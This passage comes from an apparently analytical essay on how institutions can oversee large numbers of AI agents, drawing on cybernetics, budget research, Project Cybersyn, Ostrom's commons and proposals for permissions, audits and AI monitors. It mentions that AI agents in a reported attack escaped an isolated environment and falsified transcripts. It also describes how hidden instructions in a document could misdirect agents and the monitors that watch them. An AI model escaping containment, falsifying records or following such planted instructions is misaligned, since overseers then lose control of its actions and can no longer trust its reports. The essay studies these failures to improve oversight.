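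In everyday work the overseer is often the user. Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, has an optional mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs special permission. The reviewer can block the action or require the user to confirm it. In preliminary tests on records of the July attack, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The reviewer attenuates what reaches the user, who sees a few doubtful requests instead of hundreds of routine ones. But it also determines which requests are doubtful, so the user has no chance to object to an action it approves without confirmation.

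For a related reason, the rates at which users approve an agent's requests or interrupt it do not by themselves show how carefully they oversee it. If one request in 200 is harmful, a user who approves everything without looking will make the right decision 99.5 per cent of the time, and an attentive user would approve almost as many requests. To tell them apart, someone would have to count the harmful requests each let through.

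## Histories and statistics of human institutions as regulators

OpenAI rewrote its rules for alerts within weeks of the July attack. Governments usually adjust more slowly, and their budgets record the adjustments in numbers. Each year a government divides its money among problems such as crime, disease and flooding, and analysts can compare the changes in spending with those a steady response would have produced.

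### Budgets that barely move and then jump

*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found that most yearly changes in the budgets of European and North American democracies were tiny. Compared with the bell-shaped normal distribution, moderate changes were rarer and very large ones much more common. Yearly changes would follow the normal distribution if governments responded in proportion to many small, unrelated pieces of news. The pattern of tiny and very large changes appeared in both parliamentary and presidential systems, though local budgets jumped less than national ones.

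The theory behind this work is punctuated equilibrium, which Workman (2024) summarizes as incremental changes interrupted by quick, drastic ones. Researchers usually test for it with kurtosis, a measure that is high when a distribution has a tall peak and fat tails. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

Suppose the right budget for a programme rises or falls by £1 million each year, with equal odds. A government that adjusts the budget every year only ever changes it by £1 million. A government that waits until the budget is £5 million out will, on average, change nothing for 24 years out of 25 and then move £5 million at once. The yearly changes have the same variance for both governments, but their kurtosis is 1 for the first and 25 for the second. The second government's budget is also wrong by £1.6 million on average.

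Jones and Baumgartner explain the waiting mainly by limits on attention. A government can deal seriously with only a few problems at a time, so errors build up in the others until one becomes too large to ignore. A second cause is institutional friction, meaning the difficulty of getting enough people to agree. Baumgartner (2009) found that, within each country studied, institutions where decisions were harder to make had higher kurtosis. The comparison is useful because institutions in the same country face much the same events. The finding fits the example, in which raising the threshold from £2 million to £5 million raises the kurtosis from 4 to 25. But friction is probably not the only cause, since Workman notes that the pattern also occurs in authoritarian regimes, whose leaders can overrule opponents more easily.

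Large, sudden changes in spending can also be explained without inattention or friction. Wars, recessions and epidemics arrive suddenly, so even a government that responded perfectly would make sudden changes. Small programmes can show huge percentage changes, as when spending rises from £1 million to £3 million. Pooling different programmes can also create fat tails. If half of all programmes have normally distributed changes with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, and the other half have a standard deviation of 5 per cent, the combined distribution has a kurtosis of about 5.6, even though no programme waits for errors to accumulate. Comparisons of Danish and American spending have found large differences between categories that the overall distribution hides.

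The exact shape of the distribution is also uncertain. Jones and colleagues described it as a power law, which appears as a straight line when the size and frequency of changes are plotted on logarithmic scales. Other distributions can look almost straight on such a plot, especially if there are few extreme cases. Jones, also first author of the earlier paper, urged caution about this method with Fatke and Breunig in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (2020). Workman reports a similar debate about whether L-kurtosis, a version of the measure that makes institutions easier to compare, captures what the theory is about. These doubts concern the formula more than the basic observation that budgets change little in most years and occasionally change a great deal.

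Budget figures record what governments did, not whether it worked. A flat budget may mean neglect, or it may mean that a reserve or a local office is absorbing the problem. But if the attention explanation is even partly right, a public agency's effective variety is smaller than its list of legal powers suggests, because most of those powers lie unused while its leaders are busy with something else. Waiting to act until a gap reaches a fixed size is tolerable if the gap drifts but dangerous if it grows by itself, because a problem large enough to attract attention may double again before anyone can agree on a response.

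### An organisation designed around scarce attention

Stafford Beer, a British cybernetician, tried to design organisations whose leaders would not need to attend to everything. He became a manager in the steel industry after the Second World War, and began applying cybernetics there after a friend gave him Norbert Wiener's book on the subject in 1950. His viable system model, based on the human nervous system, sets out five functions that he thought any organisation needs to survive.

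| Function | What it does | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Local management | Runs the daily business of one basic unit | A ward treats its own patients |
| Coordination | Stops units from disrupting each other | Wards share a timetable for the operating theatres |
| Operational management | Divides resources among the units and checks their reports | Managers assign nurses and visit wards unannounced |
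| Development | Studies the outside world and the future | Planners estimate how many elderly patients will come |
| Policy | Settles what the organisation is for, and balances present needs against future ones | The board decides which services to offer |

The model repeats at every level. A ward is a small organisation with all five functions, and the hospital is a unit of a health service. Each unit has wide autonomy, so it can deal with most disturbances without asking anyone. Suppose a hospital's wards face 1,000 problems a day and settle 95 per cent of them. Managers receive the other 50, and if they also settle 95 per cent, the board receives two or three. If both levels settled only 80 per cent, the board would receive 40. Small losses of competence or authority at lower levels can therefore overwhelm the people at the top.

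The same filtering can hide an emergency. Beer's example was a hospital patient whose fever would go unnoticed in the patients' average temperature. If 99 patients are at 37 degrees and one is at 40, the average is 37.03. He therefore added alarms called algedonic signals, after the Greek words for pain and pleasure. When a unit's performance falls well short of what it could achieve, the unit has a limited time to correct the problem. If the unit fails, the alarm goes to the next level and can reach the top without passing through the ordinary reports. An unusually good result can travel the same way, so that others can copy it.

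The time limits protect local autonomy, but they add to the loop delay. If wards and managers each have six hours to solve a problem, the board doesn't hear of it for twelve hours. A designer can shorten the limits for dangerous faults, but only if someone knows in advance which faults are dangerous.

de Raadt (1992), in *Cybernetic Filters and Management Information Systems*, applied similar reasoning to the reports that computers produce for managers. He proposed filters that would keep noise out of the "customary heaps of computer printouts", prevent managers from intervening where they could not help, and send each disturbance to the level best able to deal with it. Ashby's law enters the design through response time, which depends on it. The hardest part is the last, because a filter can send a disturbance to the right level only if it can recognise what kind of disturbance it is. The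 public inbox that delayed OpenAI's warning to the Australian government was a filter without this ability.

### Testing the viable system model

Beer claimed that his five functions were both necessary and sufficient for an organisation to remain viable, meaning able to maintain a separate existence. Consultants and researchers have described many successful applications of his model in companies, public bodies and whole countries. Schwaninger and Scheef (2016), in *A Test of the Viable System Model*, knew of no published report of an unsuccessful one, probably more because of what people choose to publish than because of how well the model works.

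Schwaninger and Scheef therefore tried to refute it with a survey. At a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria, they collected 349 completed questionnaires, mostly from senior managers, of which 261 were usable. Respondents answered 40 questions about how well the functions worked in their organisations. They also rated their organisation's culture on scales between opposites, such as open and closed, adaptive and unadaptive, or modest and arrogant. The researchers used these culture ratings as a proxy for viability.

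The five functions, together with the organisation's age and size, accounted for 48.5 per cent of the variation in culture ratings. Local management, coordination, development and policy were each associated with a better rating. Operational management had a slight negative association, which was stronger in small firms. Schwaninger and Scheef suggested that central management had taken on new forms, such as teams and networks, that their questions did not capture. This is possible, but they thought of it after seeing the result. Operational management was associated with better culture when analysed on its own, and the association became negative only when the analysis took the other four functions into account. The functions tend to be strong or weak together, so each one's contribution is hard to isolate.

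The survey also did not support Beer's prediction that organisations run into trouble when one function is much stronger than another, for example when managers absorbed in daily operations overwhelm a weak planning department. The spread between an organisation's scores made no significant difference to its culture rating.

The survey has a more basic weakness as a test of survival, because every organisation in it still existed. About 60 per cent of them had no function that scored above 3 on a five-point scale. If survival required strong functions, those organisations should already have failed, although a weak function is not the same as a missing one. Each respondent also rated both the functions and the culture, so a contented manager could have scored both highly. Two earlier dissertations that Schwaninger and Scheef describe came closer to measuring survival. One found that looking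 outward and ahead helped the viability of start-ups, and the other found that groups of specialists at Siemens lasted longer when the five functions were stronger. Both had little data. On this evidence, the model is a sensible checklist for finding gaps in an organisation, but nobody has shown that following it is enough for survival.

Other critics object to the model itself. Schwaninger and Scheef cite one who thought it too general. They also cite Ulrich, who argued in 1983 that its logic allows organisations to dominate the people in them. The same complaint had already come up in Chile, where Beer tried to apply his ideas to a national economy.

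### Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in November 1970. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Project Cybersyn*, he wanted to make the country socialist by peaceful and constitutional means, and one of his priorities was to transfer foreign-owned and privately owned companies to the state. Historian Eden Medina's *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) describes how Project Cybersyn built an early computer network to help manage the growing public sector.

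By the end of 1971 the government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. It had planned to take over fewer than a quarter of the firms it expropriated that year, partly because workers sometimes seized factories on their own. It also divided the management posts equally among the parties of the governing coalition, regardless of the talent each party had. Some of the new managers were unqualified or corrupt, and some workers refused to take orders from a manager of a different party. According to Medina, the sector became harder to monitor every day.

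Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer in the state development agency, knew Beer's books and wrote to him in July 1971. Beer spent ten days in Chile that November preparing a plan with a small team, and on 12 November he explained it to Allende. Allende, who had trained as a pathologist, easily followed the model's comparison with the nervous system. He insisted that the system be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". When Beer reached the policy function at the top of the model, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said "At last, el pueblo" (the people).

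The design had four parts. Telex machines carried production figures from factories to Santiago, where a computer program looked for statistically unusual changes. The program was meant to warn the factory's own managers first, and to alert the level above only if they did not solve the problem within a set time. A separate program simulated the economy, and an operations room with screens was meant to let a small group decide what to do. The design followed Beer's model closely, with local autonomy backed by alarms. But Chile never finished implementing it, as Medina (2011) notes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, and a military coup ended Allende's government in September 1973.

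Project Cybersyn's best-known use came in October 1972, when Chilean truck owners went on strike and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Food and fuel could no longer move by the usual routes. Officials used the project's telex network to find out where goods were short, which roads were open and which trucks were still running, and then sent the trucks where people needed them most. The operations room was not yet complete, so the most useful part of the project was the simplest, a quick way to exchange messages over long distances. The network gave the government more channel capacity, but the responses still depended on trucks, drivers and officials willing to cooperate.

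Some participants believed that the network saved the government that month. The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe how the government would have fared with telephones but no telex network. The government also took other measures, and the strike ended in early November after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The episode does show that people can organise a response to a disturbance their system's designers did not foresee, if they have a fast communication channel and some spare means of acting.

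Historians and critics also disagree about who was meant to control whom. Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) describes a project that let "powerful men" make decisions about production, labour and transport in real time. Medina gives more weight to the attempt to protect the autonomy of factories, but she does not treat the question as settled. She describes arguments over the design that mirrored the wider struggle between centralisation and decentralisation in Allende's Chile. The same telex line can carry a factory's request for help or an order from the capital, and the system's diagram does not determine which will be more common. Even Allende's remark can be read two ways, since he often equated his own leadership with the rule of the people.

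Cybersyn is weak evidence for or against Ashby's law, because Chile's worst economic troubles, including inflation, shortages and the loss of foreign credit, came from outside the factories or from national policy. Better production figures could help managers spot a shortage of parts, but they could not provide foreign currency or end the truck owners' strike.

### Many small regulators

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied regulators that had no central designer. She collected cases from around the world in which people who shared a fishery, forest or irrigation system made and enforced their own rules, some of which lasted for centuries, along with cases in which they failed. Many economists had thought that users would ruin a shared resource unless a government took charge or someone divided it into private property. Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

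One of her cases is the inshore fishery at Alanya, in Turkey. In the early 1970s about a hundred fishers competed for the best sites, sometimes violently. After about a decade of trial and error, they settled on a rotation. Each September they listed the fishing sites, spaced so that a net at one would not block fish from reaching the next, and drew lots for them. From then until January every boat moved one site east each day, and after January they moved west, so everyone got an equal chance at the migrating fish.

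In Ashby's terms, the rule is a powerful constraint. A regulator choosing afresh each morning among all the ways to assign forty boats to forty sites would need 159 bits of instructions. After a single draw in September, the rotation determines every later day's assignments. Nobody has to forecast where the fish will be, because each boat's good and bad sites even out over the season. Enforcement takes little effort, since a fisher who is due at a good site will notice at once if somebody else is there.

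A distant ministry would have found it hard to write this rule, because the rule depends on the shape of one stretch of coast. Ostrom used "polycentric" for arrangements in which many decision centres, often overlapping, govern independently. Such arrangements have an advantage when nobody knows which rule will work. If each rule has a one-in-five chance of suiting a group of similar bays, a single national rule will probably fail in all of them. If ten of those bays each try a different rule, and the results are independent, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will find a rule that works, and the others can copy it. Overlap also provides a backup, because a regional court or council may act when a village does not.

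Local rules fail when the people they bind keep changing or the problem crosses their boundaries. At Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, Ostrom found that trawlers, small boats, sport fishers and tourist charter boats competed for the fish, and no local body managed to bind them all. One large disturbance can also overwhelm many small regulators, as the multi-scale version of Ashby's law implies. The arrangements that lasted usually had clear limits on who could use the resource, users who expected to stay, monitors who answered to them, and penalties that began small and rose with repeated offences.

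An ecosystem of AI agents lacks several of these conditions by default. An operator can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon, then shut them down and start more under other names, so an agent has no reputation among other agents to lose. The companies and people who run agents remain, so they could be the members of such an arrangement if each agent could be traced to one of them. A platform where agents trade or share software could then set its own limits and learn from other platforms' mistakes. It would still need help with an agent that harmed people outside the platform.

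### Powers and speeds of present-day AI regulators

Alanya and the better-run parts of Chile's public sector show that people can regulate systems they cannot predict. They did so by constraining behaviour, leaving most decisions to those on the spot and changing rules that failed. But Alanya's fishers took about ten years to find their rule, governments usually set budgets once a year, and Cybersyn's factories were to report once a day. An error that doubled every hour would grow almost 17-million-fold between one daily report and the next. Evidence from such cases cannot show that the same methods would work at the speed of software, unless something else slows the errors down or responds first.

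Public bodies that oversee AI can respond in more ways than a stock exchange that halts trading, but they respond more slowly. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal suits problems with many different causes, but it can't recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

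These powers depend on reports. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act gives providers two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, to make a first report of a serious incident, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The reporting period begins when the provider learns that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI learned that it was responsible only after the attack ended, so a regulator relying on such a report could have influenced the next test but not the attack. In the Medicare portal case, the reporting period might not have begun for nearly two months.

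The British and American governments founded their national testing bodies, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, without the legal power to order a halt. These bodies examine models by agreement with the developers. Their tests can give a regulator better information before a model is released, but somebody else must act on the findings.

More staff would remove only some of these delays. A hundred people, each reading one message every ten seconds, could have read everything on the OpenAI agents' message board in about two hours, but they couldn't have started until somebody had noticed the board, kept a copy and let them see it.

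## Proposals for giving institutions enough variety

An institution can hire more people to read what agents write, but it can't hire as fast as operators can start new agents. Some writers conclude that people will inevitably lose control. Others propose restricting what agents can do or letting machines do most of the monitoring. Hardly anyone has tested these proposals on working agents, so the case for or against them is still mostly theoretical.

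### Whether human decisions grow with the system

According to the pessimistic argument, people can lose control of a large AI system even if it tries to leave them in charge. Suppose the system is completely honest, recognises every problem it meets and asks a team of people whenever it is unsure what they would want. As the system grows, it asks more questions, but the team can't think any faster. Eventually the questions arrive faster than the team can answer them, and people lose control.

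The law of requisite variety supports only the last step of this argument, that a team with a fixed capacity must fail once the questions that need different answers exceed that capacity. The argument also assumes that such questions multiply as a system grows, which the law doesn't imply and which may be true of only some systems. If a system becomes ten times as large while the share of its decisions that need a person falls to a tenth of what it was, the team's workload stays the same. People can also answer a question with a general rule that settles many later ones.

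*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for governing agents inside companies, points out that automated deployment lets a company add agents as fast as it wants. Because doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the possible interactions, the paper argues that the better a company becomes at deploying agents, the sooner its overseers will fail to keep up. But many interactions will never need a human decision, and how fast the number of decisions grows has to be measured in each system.

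In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues from a different premise that people can't fully control advanced AI. He deliberately considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, and leaves the cases in between for later work. His conclusion also depends on his standard of success, because he holds that where human survival is at risk, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

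The value of partial success depends on how single outcomes add up. Ashby observed that success over a long series of disturbances needs its own definition. Someone with three lottery tickets does well if one of them wins, but someone tried three times for murder does badly if only one jury acquits. Yampolskiy's standard suits dangers like the murder trials, where a single failure is final. Even a yearly risk of one in a thousand adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a century. Most mistakes by present-day agents are harmful but not final, so a regulator that prevents most of them is worth having. Yampolskiy's argument doesn't show otherwise, but success with present-day agents wouldn't answer his worry about superintelligence.

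### Controlling outcomes instead of agents

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people may keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system. In their example, a delivery company sets limits for its drivers and pays a bonus for meeting targets instead of directing their every move. People can also lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. A town can still have a reliable food supply when one supplier's agents go wrong, if other suppliers can deliver.

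This is a good reply to the claim that people must answer every question an AI system raises. The town needs responses only to events that threaten its food, which may be far fewer than the events inside its suppliers' computers. Chin and colleagues accept an uncomfortable consequence of the definition, which is that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If agents disrupt all the suppliers at once, the town goes hungry even though no AI system has taken control.

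Watching outcomes is also a form of error control, so the town learns of a failure only after deliveries have stopped. Where the harm would be irreversible, somebody still has to watch or restrict the agents themselves.

### Restricting what agents can do

The easiest way to help an overseer may be to limit what the agents can do. Telukunta and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, credentials that give access only to the tools its task requires, and caps on spending and running time. A gateway between the agent and its tools would enforce the caps, because an agent may not follow a limit stated only in its instructions.

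Giving each agent its own identity narrows the search for the cause of an incident, though it doesn't stop the agent from doing anything. If a thousand agents share one credential, as many of OpenAI's did before the July attack, a log entry leaves about 10 bits of uncertainty about which of them acted. With separate credentials, the entry identifies the agent, unless one agent has stolen another's credential.

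Restricting an agent's permissions directly reduces the variety of its possible actions. An agent that can choose among 20 tools at each of five steps has 3.2 million possible sequences, while an agent with four tools has 1,024. Most of those sequences would never need a distinct response, so the overseer's work may fall by much less than the number of sequences. Speed limits give the overseer more time to respond. During a ten-minute review, an agent that acts 100 times a minute takes 1,000 actions, while an agent limited to one action a minute takes ten.

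Standard protocols make agents' logs easier to compare. If twenty companies keep logs in twenty formats, an agency needs twenty ways to read them before it can compare anything. Telukunta and colleagues favour open standards for such records. They also want a register of the memory and message channels each workflow shares with others, and they would block the deployment of any agent with an unregistered link.

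Separate environments limit how far a failure can spread. Let *k* be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If *k* is 0.5, one initial failure leads to an average of two failures in total, including itself. If *k* is 0.9, the average total is ten. At 1 or above, only the size of the system limits the cascade. Telukunta and colleagues propose dividing agents into cells with few links between them. If 10,000 agents work in cells of 50, a cascade that can't cross between cells reaches at most 50 agents. But the cells may share a model, and a faulty update to that model would reach all 200 cells at once.

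Permissions also can't prevent every harmful combination of actions. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, imagines two agents in one organisation, one allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and the other allowed to send messages to a trading desk. Each stays within its permissions, but if information from the documents reaches the desk, the organisation has broken the barrier between the two. Somebody has to check how information moves between the agents as well as each agent's own actions.

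Published incidents give some support to simple restrictions. Telukunta and colleagues classified 62 documented failures of AI agents and attributed 52 of them mainly to weak control of a single agent. But their method favoured this result because it assigned each failure to the earliest control that could have interrupted it. They also relied on AI models to classify the cases, with the first author settling disagreements. In a second study, they examined the documentation of 22 tools for managing agents. None fully covered interactions between agents, and only three covered them in part. Companies can buy tools to restrict a single agent, but may have to build their own to watch for cascades.

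Every restriction rules out some useful work, since an agent that can't send messages can't do a job that requires them. Restrictions bind only operators who accept them or can be compelled to. Yampolskiy notes a general view that restricted environments and off switches are at best temporary measures against a superintelligence. OpenAI's agents got out of an environment meant to isolate them, even though they were not superintelligent.

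### Audits and records

Restrictions work only while somebody checks that they are still in place, and companies often check through occasional audits. Janssen argues that a single audit is the wrong kind of tool if it is the only oversight of agents that choose their own actions, because it happens once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. He presents this as an informal application of the law of requisite variety, not a proof.

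The argument is strongest about delay. If a fault appears at a random time, the next yearly audit is six months away on average, and the next daily audit is half a day away. But an audit can also check a control that keeps working afterwards. If an auditor confirms that a gateway blocks every payment above £1,000, the gateway will keep blocking them until somebody changes it. The audit goes out of date when the gateway or the agents' access to it changes, so companies could repeat it after each change instead of once a year.

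Continuous records shorten the wait, but even a complete record can fail to answer the question. In the example of the two agents and the trading desk, an ordinary log shows that one agent opened a file, that the other sent a message, and that both had permission. It doesn't show whether the message drew on the file. Under Janssen's criterion, a record can settle such a question only if it labels events with the categories that matter in law, such as "confidential", and shows how those events are related, such as which source a message came from. Without this information, more log entries add storage and reading time but don't settle the question.

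The criterion is a minimum, because labels and links make a record readable but do not ensure that it is true. The agents in the July attack had falsified parts of some transcripts. A log also cannot be used to trace information that a person copies by hand from one screen to another. Janssen has designed a test in which three panels of experts judge the same cases, one using a bare log, one a log with links, and one a log with both links and labels. If the first panel does as well as the third, the criterion is wrong or trivial. He has not yet reported results.

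This distinction could matter under the EU AI Act. For high-risk systems, Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 14 requires that people be able to understand a system, intervene in it and override it. A company might keep all the required logs and still be unable to show that anyone could have intervened in time. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Telukunta and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still give that month as the start of the oversight duty. The delay gives companies more time to find out whether their overseers can cope, but it also means regulators will wait longer to see how Article 14 works in practice.

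### Building a regulator to do the work

Better records let an overseer learn more, but someone or something still has to respond. The last chapter of Ashby's book is about amplifying regulation, and he explains in the preface that hierarchies of regulators make this possible. In the second-to-last chapter, he shows how a small amount of human choice can produce a large amount of regulation.

His example is a water bath. Draughts and cold objects cool it, and sunshine warms it. Each of these three disturbances needs its own response. If 400 of them occur in a year, they can come in 3^400 different sequences, a variety of 634 bits. The owner could stand by the bath all year and respond to each one, or build a machine with a rule that pairs each kind of disturbance with a response. There are only 27 such rules, so choosing one takes less than 5 bits. For as long as the machine lasts, it responds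 to each disturbance. The law still holds, because the machine has to handle all 634 bits in the owner's place.

The method works only when disturbances repeat, because a machine with rules for certain disturbances has no rule for a new one. Ashby's example of an exception was an observatory preparing for a supernova, which its director would probably see only once. He thought such cases were uncommon in ordinary regulation, but they may be more common among AI agents, whose abilities change with each new model.

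The engineer Rahul Chandel makes a modern case for such machines in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM. He describes a messaging platform that delivered two million messages a second in 47 markets, while each new algorithm waited weeks for legal and compliance review. He proposes writing the rules into the software so that it enforces them itself. A reader objected that nobody should combine the governor and the governed in one system. Chandel replied that people would still write the rules, and that the software would stop and call a person when a case was complicated. People would then remain in charge of the slower loop, as Ashby's owner was. His reply does not explain how the software would recognise a complicated case, and he gives no data on how often it has done so.

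Telukunta and colleagues express the need for amplification as a condition:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

Here G is the factor by which tools such as automatic sorting and summaries multiply what people can handle. Under the proposal, the condition must hold at the busiest moment, not just on average, and agents would not be deployed where it fails. This is a sensible way to plan, but it can't be used to measure anything until somebody works out which agent behaviours need different responses.

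In a second formula in the same paper, the entropy of the overseers' responses, H(O), must be at least H(A) − H(A|O), where A is the agents' behaviour. This sets no requirement, because the right-hand side is the information that O and A share, which can never exceed H(O). A company whose overseers always did nothing would pass, since H(O) would be zero and their inaction would reveal nothing about the agents, making the right-hand side zero too.

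Delegating to people can also amplify a regulator. Telukunta and colleagues propose letting each team supervise its own agents within company-wide limits, with the most serious alarms going straight to an executive, an idea they take from Stafford Beer. This works only if the delegates actually check the work. Chin and colleagues describe a Starbucks promotion in South Korea in May 2026 for a tumbler called a "tank". The promotion fell on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, and its slogan, which came from an AI tool, caused a boycott. Seven people had reportedly taken part in a four-stage approval. Some signed without opening the attachments, and somebody added the slogan later without sending it for approval. Adding reviewers may help little if each one relies on the others to check.

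Giving the delegates more powers also has a drawback. In their work on designing agents, Wang and colleagues note that choosing from a larger set of responses takes more capacity. They suggest using a small set for routine work and opening the full set only when the small one fails. An emergency team could do the same, with a short list of actions that anyone on duty may take and a longer one for specialists.

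### A capacity budget

Simple arithmetic can show whether an oversight plan is feasible. Suppose an institution is responsible for 30,000 agents that each raise one flag a day, and a person needs ten minutes to review a flag. Reviewing every flag would take 5,000 hours a day, which would require 625 people working eight hours each.

Suppose that a filter passes only 1 per cent of the flags to people. Reviewing these 300 flags takes 50 hours, so the work needs seven people. If 30 of the original flags were serious and the filter catches 90 per cent of those, people see 27 and the filter discards three. The table's figures depend on people recognising every serious flag they review.

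| | No filter | With filter | With filter, ten times as many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags raised each day | 30,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Flags people review | 30,000 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Full-time reviewers | 625 | 6.25 | 62.5 |
| Serious flags missed | 0 | 3 | 30 |

This cuts the staff needed a hundredfold but misses about 1,100 serious flags a year. An institution might accept that if the missed flags concern wrongly cancelled orders, but not if they concern attacks on hospitals.

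The last column shows the pessimistic premise, with ten times as many agents producing ten times as many serious flags, or 300 a day. Even a perfect filter, which passed only those flags, would leave 50 hours of work a day. Seven people could just manage that, but any further growth would overwhelm them. The institution would then have to hire more people, speed up reviews, make serious events rarer or find responses that deal with many events at once. If the 300 flags came from three faulty updates, for example, people might need to make only three decisions, provided that someone noticed the common cause.

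The average number of flags also doesn't show how many can arrive on a bad day. If one faulty update makes 30,000 agents raise ten flags each, the filter passes 3,000, which would take seven reviewers about nine working days even if nothing else arrived. The institution needs to set a rule for such a day in advance, such as suspending all agents with the new update until the queue is shorter.

### AI systems that monitor AI agents

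The filter in this budget would probably be an AI system, because simple rules can't judge most of what agents write. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law article that compares AI agents with human representatives such as employees and investment advisers, describes AI monitoring as promising but possibly dangerous. Kolt doubts that human monitoring is enough by itself, because agents may act too fast and in too many places, and some of their work, such as business decisions, is hard to evaluate even with plenty of time. He also cites the basic difficulty that companies ask people to judge systems built to outperform people. But AI monitors have the same weaknesses as other AI systems, and if they lead people to trust agents more, a failure could do wider damage.

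Kolt adds that monitoring identifies problems without penalising or preventing them. The 27 serious flags that reach a reviewer are useful only if the reviewer can stop the behaviour that was flagged. Kolt is sceptical that penalties would deter AI agents, which don't by default value money or freedom. The simulated market described earlier, in which fines reduced collusion, is a partial counterexample. Its agents were instructed to pursue profit, so a fine counted against their goal. For an agent without such a goal, the penalty would have to fall on the company that runs it.

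Adding a second monitor helps only as far as its faults differ from those of the first. Suppose two monitors each miss three of the 30 serious flags a day. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same flag about once every three days. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, they both miss about 1.6 flags a day. If they share all their faults, they both miss the same three flags a day, as many as one monitor would miss alone.

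The monitor may also share faults with the agents it watches. If an agent wrongly classifies an action as harmless, a monitor running the same model may make the same error. An attacker can exploit these shared faults. Telukunta and colleagues describe how a document with hidden instructions could misdirect an agent, spread false entries through a memory that other agents use, and then shape the summaries that overseers read. A monitor that reads the same text might follow the same instructions. For the most critical work, Telukunta and colleagues recommend using different underlying models or proving that the models fail independently.

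Buying a model from a different company may not add enough variety. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies held 88 per cent of the market for business access to language models in late 2025, and they warn that models with overlapping training data are likely to make similar mistakes. They suggest duties that increase with a company's importance, like existing rules that require the largest banks to hold more capital as their importance rises. Bank regulators keep the highest category empty to discourage any bank from growing into it.

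Someone must also regulate the monitors. This need not lead to an endless chain of supervisors, because checking a monitor takes far fewer decisions than doing its work. But the obvious check, random sampling, is slow. In the budget above, the filter discards 29,700 flags a day, of which three are serious. A person who samples them at random will read about 9,900 for each serious one, which takes 1,650 hours.

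Inserting known dangerous cases and counting how many the monitor catches takes much less work. If it catches 90 out of 100, its true catch rate for such cases is probably between about 83 and 95 per cent. Telukunta and colleagues recommend running similar drills with staged faults and measuring how quickly people answer alarms. But testers can insert only the kinds of danger they have thought of. A good score is little evidence that the monitor will catch a new kind, so random samples remain useful even though they rarely find anything. The testers should also work independently of whoever built the monitor, which answers part of the objection to systems that govern themselves.

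Chin and colleagues propose giving AI systems more responsibility in small steps, as an employer does with a new employee, and taking some of it back when results get worse. They cite Klarna, a payments company whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 people and cut the time to resolve a query from eleven minutes to under two. Service later got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna began hiring people again. The assistant had increased the number of conversations the company could handle but reduced the variety of problems it could solve, and the average time per query did not show this loss.

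Klarna could reverse its decision because it could still find people who knew the work. Such people may become harder to find the longer people rely on machines. Chin and colleagues also cite randomised trials in which participants used an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They went on to solve 57 per cent of fraction problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. Supervising agents is a different task from solving fractions, but an institution that wants to be able to switch its monitors off should have its staff review some cases without them.
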